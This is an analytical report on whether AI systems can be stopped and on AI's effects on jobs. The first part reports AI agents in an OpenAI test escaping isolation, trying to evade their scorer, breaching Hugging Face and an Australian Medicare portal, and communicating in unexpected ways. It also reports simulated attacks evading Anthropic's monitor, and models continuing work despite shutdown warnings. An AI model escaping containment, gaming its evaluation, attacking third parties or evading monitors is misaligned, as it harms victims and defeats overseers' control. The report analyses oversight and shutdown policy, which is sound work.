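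Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it. Hugging Face could shut intruders out of its own systems, but it could not have turned off OpenAI's agents because it had no control over OpenAI's test. OpenAI could turn them off, but it did not trace the attack to them until four days later. If OpenAI's agents had moved on to a victim with weaker defences, Hugging Face's success would not have protected it.

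OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier signs of trouble. It says that agents used an internal system to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and that agents caused an outage in early July by compromising the same system. It also says that the guardrails on OpenAI's commercial products would have recognised the July activity as unsafe, so OpenAI seems to have monitored its customers' agents more carefully than the more dangerous ones in its own laboratory.

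OpenAI has since added an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes a pause the default when staff are unsure, whereas Fable kept running for an afternoon in June because of doubt. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

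The rule helps only if the monitor raises the alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. Half of the attacks escaped the monitor in all ten runs, and it caught only eight of the 40 every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so everyday misbehaviour may be easier to spot. A superintelligence trying to avoid notice would presumably be harder to spot.

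In a third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the agent had done serious damage, officials would have been unable for about three months to warn patients or demand that it be stopped.

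Perez treats the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI systems now act against the mechanisms meant to contain or stop them. The agents did break out of their isolation and begin trying to evade the scorer, but he describes no case in which they resisted being turned off. Escaping from a test and refusing to shut down are different abilities, though the first would make the second easier.

In laboratory tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading models kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down, although clearer instructions stopped most of this behaviour. Nothing serious was at stake in the most thorough of those tests, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe.

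### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it hosts the model. Users send requests to computers the company controls and get back answers. They never receive the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Fable through their cloud services, but Anthropic could suspend that access too.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. If the model later proves dangerous, the developer can delete the original files and ask people to stop using their copies, but it can't force them to stop and may not know who they are. Users can also train a copy further, which may make it hard to recognise.

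One of the models that reproduced the demonstration disputed in June was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of models in its K2 series. An American order can take Fable offline in an evening, but it can't remove published weights from computers around the world. Withdrawing a stronger hosted model can therefore only delay the spread of abilities that open-weight models still lack.

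Regulators have trouble enforcing the deletion of a model even when a single company holds it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete a face-recognition model that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the Commission relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had deleted the model, because outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy survives.

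The nearest precedent for chasing copies across the internet is the Conficker worm, a harmful program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers in many countries worked together to contain it. One participant called the group a coalition of the willing that "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Schmidt had pictured people racing to switch off the last computer as a scene from a film, and containing Conficker required something similar even though the program had no intelligence.

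Agents raise a further difficulty because even a hosted agent runs in several places. The model chooses what to do, and a separate program carries out its choices, often on another company's server. Perez lists six places where somebody could intervene:

| Where somebody intervenes | Who usually controls it | What the stop fails to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Cancel instructions already issued |
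| The agent's access to tools | Company using the agent | Prevent it from trying another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud operator | Prevent a restart elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | End the program or its pending actions |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Reach chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase |
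| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Undo changes in other systems, and it may destroy the records |

None of these stops can recall a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. But the list shows that an agent depends on many things it doesn't own. A copy of an open-weight model still needs processors and electricity, and large models need a lot of both. If the developer can't stop a copy, the owner of the data centre may be able to, provided the owner knows what is running there and wants to stop it.

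In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their licence. This could cut off computing power to a copy of an AI system even if nobody had found it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that they would need protection from determined attempts to bypass them and that countries with advanced chips would have to agree to use the technology. The scheme could come close to the universal switch that President Trump described, but it would also give whoever renewed the licences enormous power over everyone else's computers.

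### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Three cases from one summer may be unusual. Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

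The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of these incidents. That sounds better than it is, because most incidents involved no stop and two careless coders could often agree by luck. Perez therefore reports a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63 per cent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was a little under halfway between that level and perfect agreement. On whether a stop had been feasible, they agreed 60 per cent of the time and κ was 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had written after previewing 200 incidents, and he decided the hard cases himself.

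Perez found no stop in 972 incidents, or about 80 per cent. He counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product afterwards didn't count. In one case, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classed the incident as having no stop. The 80 per cent therefore includes many systems that people could turn off, and sometimes did, after the harm had occurred.

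Companies and other private organisations made the decision in 76 of the 241 incidents that involved a stop, so firms do sometimes switch systems off. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies accounted for 58 stops, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

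Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in principle in every one of the 1,213 incidents. In 340 of those without a stop, somebody had the means and the authority but didn't use them. These are the most awkward cases for anyone who assumes that people will press the button. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority to require a stop or nobody had built the technology for one. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

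| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern also varied with how independently the system acted. Authority was the missing element in 87 per cent of cases involving ordinary tools, but in only 14 per cent of those involving agents. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents. Better laws might therefore help most with fraud and biased decisions, while agents need engineering as well. The physical category also includes chatbots and similar systems, which accounted for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

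Perez acknowledges that the legal share depends heavily on a choice he made in advance. He classed deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps because he judged that the main things missing were a duty to remove them and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that software can't reliably screen such material would class many of those cases as technical instead.

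The database is biased because it collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented all harm would rarely appear in it. Nobody knows what share of AI incidents people report, and half of those in the database date from 2024 or later. The two models could also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He had deliberately chosen hard cases, so he warns against applying this error rate to the whole set.

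The record contains little that bears on the fear of takeover. Only about 10 per cent of the incidents involved agents, and Perez found just two in which a system appeared to resist being stopped. Neither looks much like a machine trying to preserve itself. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, though Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to stop. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept raising the same political topic in unrelated conversations despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

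These cases don't show that such resistance will stay rare, because most of the systems could not have understood that anyone was trying to stop them, and the database snapshot dates from May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The study is better evidence that people often fail to interrupt harms when they could, at least when the harm is modest or spread among many victims. People may react faster to an obvious catastrophe, but a database of mostly smaller harms can't show whether they would.

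### Who may order a stop

Laws could make the third step easier by settling in advance who may order a stop and when. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop it. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, were aimed at a system in operation. The others mostly target the service or its use.

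The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or education, be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The supplier must build in this ability, and a company using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think there is a serious risk. Public authorities may not use this stop function themselves, but they can order a dangerous system off the market. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

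The Act also requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which it doesn't define. A 2013 train disaster in Quebec shows why a safe state can matter. A fire broke out on the locomotive of a parked oil train, and firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine. Without the engine supplying air to the brakes, the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. A company may therefore have a better reason than profit to hesitate before turning off an AI system that runs part of a hospital or power grid, because doing so could endanger people. That danger grows as people come to depend on such systems.

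South Korea gives officials a more direct power. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official might request a shutdown from a company that hasn't built one. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated body behind it, would work in an emergency.

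US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

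In early October the bill was still with a House subcommittee. As of December 2026 it has only weeks left, because it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it had been law in June, the government might not have been able to use it against Fable, because the Secretary could act only after a defined incident. The bill would apply to companies that operate AI systems but not to cloud providers or chip makers, so it would do little about a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

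Waiting for an incident makes an order to stop easier to justify. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. The two crashes had killed 346 people. The American regulator was the last major one to act, but it had clear power to ground the aircraft and used it against one of the country's largest manufacturers. By contrast, when the US government halted deepwater drilling on other rigs as a precaution after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, a court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government had to issue a second order.

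In June, Anthropic similarly complained that officials had recalled a whole model over one narrow finding. Aviation regulators could wait for a crash because they could still ground the remaining aircraft afterward. People who fear an AI takeover think the first serious incident might leave nobody able to order a shutdown.

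## What employment records show about AI and jobs

Economic harm is easier to study than an AI takeover because it leaves records as it happens. Employers keep payrolls, and governments count the people who claim unemployment benefit. These records show who has work, but they rarely show why others don't. Employers' explanations can mislead. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a worry about "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for job cuts they are making because of poor results or overhiring during the pandemic.

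### How researchers look for an effect

Most studies compare occupations with high and low AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or are used for. A widely used scale, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in Science in 2024, starts from a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half a task if the model would need additional software to do so. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, and a model could speed up four that much on its own and two more with extra software. The bookkeeper's score is (4 + ½ × 2) / 10 = 0.5. On a scale of this kind, Frank and colleagues put construction work at 0.07 and computing and mathematics at 0.74.

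An accountant who has never used a chatbot gets the same score as one who uses it all day, so other scales measure actual use. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by task and separates automation, where the user hands the task over, from augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. This is closer to what happens at work, but it covers only one company's product.

Researchers then usually split occupations into five groups by exposure and compare how employment changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison isolates AI's effect only if the groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That is a strong assumption, because exposed jobs are mostly office jobs and are more likely to require a degree and to suit working from home. Anything else that hurt office employment after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

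A fixed score also misses changes inside a job. If a company keeps its bookkeepers but stops asking them to type up invoices, a count of its bookkeepers won't show the change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised work became less exposed to AI on average. Fewer advertisements for the exposed kinds of job accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, and changes to the tasks listed within the same kind of job accounted for 39.5 per cent.

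### The 19 per cent shortfall

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

The employment records show no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

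Workers aged 22 to 25 had a very different experience. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, their employment fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups, employment of people the same age grew by about 10 per cent. If there had been 100 young workers on each side at the start, there would now be 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide one by the other:

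0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers, and employment in these occupations grew by about 10 per cent among people aged 35 to 49.

Almost half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. The calculation could also count the same person twice. If each group of occupations started with 100 young workers, and ten of those in exposed work became home health aides instead, the groups would have 90 and 110 workers. The calculation would then give an 18 per cent shortfall, although everyone still had a job. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, so some switching is plausible.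 Switching probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because employment in the less exposed occupations grew by between 5 and 16 per cent in every age group, and growth among the young was not unusual.

The shortfall is also small compared with the whole workforce. In a similar ADP sample tracked by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of jobs in November 2022. About 57 per cent of workers that age were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall therefore comes to a little under 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, so a serious problem for one age group barely affects the total.

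Young people's main difficulty in occupations exposed to AI is getting hired. Since 2022, workers of all ages have started and left jobs less often. Among young workers, hiring fell more in exposed occupations than in others. The rate at which they left jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, young workers' employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of automation (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Where people mostly use it for help, there was no clear fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. This difference is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence that AI is a cause, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would spare occupations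 where people use chatbots as assistants. They suggest that language models are good at knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and much worse at what people learn by practice.

Employment records show little difference in base pay between workers who are more and less exposed to AI. But base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations, so a company could cut those without changing the figures.

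### How much of the gap survives scrutiny

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

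| What the comparison allows for | Relative change (percentage points) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate and leaves it too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a larger sample of firms with records only since 2021, the estimate is 6 points rather than 19.

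How seriously to take this depends on why education matters. If AI is best at the things universities teach, then comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the comparison correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. It is hard to separate these explanations with the data, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35 per cent graduates. Among occupations with few graduates, however, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which favours AI as the explanation.

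National surveys are a bigger problem for the 19 per cent figure. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points for the same period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but disagree on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference, but the ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The decline in office work looks real, but it would be unwise to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole country.

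Government payroll records provide a better check, because they don't depend on which company runs a firm's payroll. Tucker (2026) grouped these records by industry and state in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper. In the fifth of groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy but found no evidence that it explains the rapid drop in hiring.

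Tucker describes that drop as immediate, which counts against the view that AI caused all of it. In early 2023 ChatGPT was a few months old and made frequent mistakes, and few companies had reorganised work around it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other forces probably drove the earlier losses. Other causes could have started the slowdown, with AI adding to it later.

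### Declines that AI did not start

Unemployment claims began to rise in occupations exposed to AI before ChatGPT was released. Frank and colleagues used state records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate a worker's chance of claiming unemployment benefit in each major group of occupations. That chance is typically 20 to 80 per cent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, since programmers lose their jobs less often than builders. The gap began to shrink early in 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. But the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, whereas an effect of AI should have grown as more people used it.

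The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Frank and colleagues found a large and highly significant apparent effect of AI when they left interest rates out of their analysis, but once they accounted for rates, adding an effect of AI after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. A researcher who only compared the years before and after November 2022 would have attributed the change to AI.

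This seems to contradict the payroll study, in which allowing for interest rates changed nothing, but the two teams measured the effect of interest rates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations by how they had responded to interest rates before 2020. That measure mostly reflects industries producing goods and may miss how expensive borrowing affects software companies. Frank and colleagues checked whether the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations moved with the interest rate itself, a method that could attribute to interest rates the effects of anything else that changed in 2022 and 2023. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which favours Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding on young workers.

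Unemployment claims also leave out people who have never had a job. To include them, Frank and colleagues examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to enter jobs exposed to AI. This gap, too, opened before ChatGPT was released. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the work that language models can do found jobs faster, and they earned more in their first job if it was in a highly exposed occupation. These results suggest that their skills still had value, but the salaries are estimates from a commercial model, and the analysis leaves out anyone who found no job within three years.

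Similar declines have happened without any AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same kind of government records as Tucker, for 21 states. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13 per cent in exposed industries and grew by about 9 per cent in the rest. This left the exposed industries about 20 per cent behind, which is close to the payroll figure. Employment of workers aged 35 to 44 in exposed industries fell about 5 per cent behind that of their age group. After allowing for the older workers' gap, the relative decline for younger workers is about 16 per cent.

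Meng and Chen then applied today's exposure scores to two earlier recessions and the years after them. The same calculation gives a relative decline of about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and about 18 per cent for the 2008–09 recession. Language models can't have caused either decline. When business is bad, employers find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people they have trained, so beginners suffer most.

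The comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause, though. In the earlier recessions, exposed industries shed older workers as well. This time, older workers' employment appears to have held steady or grown, although the estimate is imprecise. The recent decline among young office workers is as bad as in a recession and larger than in most periods without a downturn, yet total employment kept growing throughout. But when Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, about one shuffle in eight produced a gap as extreme as the real one, so chance in which industries did badly can't easily be ruled out.

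Weak hiring has also hurt young people outside the jobs exposed to AI. *Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that unemployment rose over three years for young workers with and without degrees, and concluded that AI was unlikely to be driving the weakness. That conclusion is reasonable for young people in general but less persuasive for young programmers, because the payroll study compares them with other people of the same age and still finds a gap.

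### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a much larger estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, which fits the payroll evidence.

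The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs depends on a forecast, unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count. The researchers projected the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 forward to 2026, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. A cause other than AI, such as an ageing workforce, would explain the whole gap of about 4.5 per cent if it slowed annual growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point after 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

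The figures on job advertisements are more directly relevant to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the wider economy, that share hardly changed. But the industries that use AI widely had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others.

White-collar hiring has recently picked up. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the country added in October. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings that month rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. Layoffs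 stayed near a record low, at 1 per cent of employment.

One month of increased openings doesn't make up for three poor years, and openings don't always lead to hires. The overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4 per cent. Still, an increase concentrated in these industries would be surprising if AI had permanently reduced the need for office workers. It is easier to explain if much of the earlier weakness was a response to interest rates and overhiring.

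### Why finding nothing may prove little

Many studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment. Such a null result may mean that AI had no effect or that the study had too little data to detect one. In one prominent example, the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI and has found no clear relative decline in the more exposed ones.

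*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large an effect such a study could have missed. Surveys suggest that between late 2024 and mid-2026 employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. These workers reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Each hour of use therefore saved a little over a third of an hour, or 0.36 hours on the survey dates that match the Budget Lab's comparison.

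If employers turned every hour saved by AI into lower employment, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, an occupation that spent 10 per cent of its time using AI would have about 3.6 per cent fewer jobs. Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using the government's monthly household survey and found that the margin of error allowed for a loss of up to about 3.9 per cent of jobs in the same occupation. The study would therefore have reported "no clear effect" even under full conversion.

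Workers save so little time that even this extreme case is hard to detect, yet it would involve 2.2 to 3.5 million people, or 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. AI could therefore have caused all of the Burning Glass Institute's 1.5 million missing jobs without contradicting the null result.

The result still limits how many jobs AI could have eliminated. If AI takes up about a twentieth of working time, an upper bound of 0.39 corresponds to a loss of roughly 2 per cent of employment. On Meng and Chen's assumptions, AI can't already have eliminated 5 or 10 per cent of American jobs, so the noise in the data is too small to hide mass unemployment.

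The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small and rests on strong assumptions. Meng and Chen assume that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, that every occupation responds the same way, and that nothing else affected exposed jobs differently. They also made several choices after seeing the results. But two other calculations support the same conclusion. A similar comparison based on an earlier paper by Chandar gave an upper bound of 0.45 against 0.35. In a separate analysis of 686 occupations, the margin of error would have to shrink by more than half to rule out full conversion.

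The time workers save with AI is unlikely to all lead to job cuts. A lawyer who drafts a contract faster may take on another client or go home early. But an estimate that assumes all the saved time becomes job cuts still isn't a strict maximum, because workers can report only the AI they use themselves. If a company installs an AI agent that handles complaints with no employee involved, the time it saves won't appear in any worker's answers.

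Danish researchers have more precise evidence of little or no effect because they know which workers use AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to government records. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Frank and colleagues note that a second round of the research still found no measurable effect on earnings, although almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use.

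This is strong evidence that using a chatbot hadn't lowered the pay of people in those jobs, but it is less informative about people who never got such a job. Humlum and Vestergaard did look at young workers. Meng and Chen report that young workers' employment in exposed jobs has declined in Denmark too, but that the decline is not especially large in workplaces that encourage AI use. If AI were replacing beginners directly, the decline ought to be larger there.

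American studies of individual firms have produced conflicting results on whether AI reduces entry-level hiring. Meng and Chen cite a 2025 study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, which found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of junior staff, and a 2026 study that linked the programming assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms in many ways, so neither finding establishes that AI caused the change in hiring. Employers might also stop recruiting because of what they expect AI to do next year. But Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

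### Which losses can be blamed on AI

The best-documented harm is to Americans in their early twenties trying to enter exposed occupations, such as programming or customer service. Payroll and government records both show that employers are hiring fewer of them than they would have if those occupations had kept pace. AI has probably caused some of this shortfall, given that it is largest where AI automates work and kept growing after interest rates fell. Nobody can say with confidence whether AI caused most of it or a small part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet answer the question definitively in their summary of the payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

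Those affected may earn less for years. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Catching up could be harder if AI has closed the usual way into an occupation, because hiring might not recover as it does after a recession. But payroll records don't track people who were never hired, so nobody knows how many found other work that suited them just as well.

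Evidence of harm to experienced workers is much weaker. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations has risen since its low point in early 2022, but the rise began before ChatGPT and has only returned the risk to about its pre-pandemic level. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations has mostly grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one exception, a Californian study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. There is little sign so far that AI has lowered anyone's base pay.

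Sceptics of an AI takeover who say that economic harm has already begun therefore have some support, though for a smaller harm than the one Bradley Love described. He expected machines to leave many people without jobs and with nowhere else to go. In October 2026 American unemployment was 4.1 per cent. Neither mass unemployment caused by AI nor an AI takeover has happened yet, but that doesn't make either improbable later.

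Employment records also lag behind changes in the technology. The payroll study ends in June 2026 and the unemployment claims in October 2025, while Humlum and Vestergaard's first surveys covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. AI agents that can finish a day's programming on their own came into wide use only towards the end of this period. Even in mid-2026, American workers used AI for only about one working hour in sixteen.

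## What economic models say about larger losses

AI has never done most of the work people now do for pay, so economists have no employment data on what would happen if it did. Instead, they build models by choosing assumptions about what machines will be able to do, then calculate the effects on output and wages. The results are therefore only as believable as the assumptions.

### How automation can raise output and lower wages

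Most of these models divide work into tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. If software takes over the invoices, demand for bookkeepers falls. But bookkeeping also becomes cheaper, so businesses may buy more of it, including the parts that still need a person. Someone may also have to check the software, which is a new task. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls the loss of old tasks displacement and the arrival of new ones reinstatement. Wages fall when displacement outweighs the gains from higher productivity and new tasks. The paper attributes the slow growth of American employment over the previous thirty years to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

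Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how wages can first rise and then fall as machines take over more tasks. In their model, output depends on every task, and extra work on one can't fully make up for too little on another, much as extra roofing can't make up for missing walls. People can do every task, but machines can do only a share of them, Φ. In a simple version, *K* units of machinery and *L* workers produce an output *Y* given by

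1/*Y* = Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*,

and each worker earns *Y*²(1 − Φ)²/*L*². The table applies this to an economy with four units of machinery per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

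Wages rise at first because workers concentrate on the tasks only people can do, which limit how much the economy can produce. Once machines can do more than about 55 per cent of tasks, so many workers share the remaining tasks that each worker adds less to output, and wages fall. At 80 per cent, four units of machinery cover four-fifths of the tasks and one worker covers the remaining fifth. Every task then gets the same amount of work, so a worker earns no more than a unit of machinery. Output is five times what it was without machines, but the wage has returned to its starting level.

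### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

How far AI will move an economy down that table is a separate question. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, gave a famously low answer in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Using studies available at the time, he estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 per cent:

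0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and machinery, would therefore rise by at most 0.66 per cent over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. In June 2026 he still expected only about 0.55 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

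The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.06 percentage points a year with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which uses the same task framework. Anthropic used records of what people do with Claude, so it could count uses that Acemoglu's sources had missed. But the people it studied had chosen its product, and it has an interest in a high estimate.

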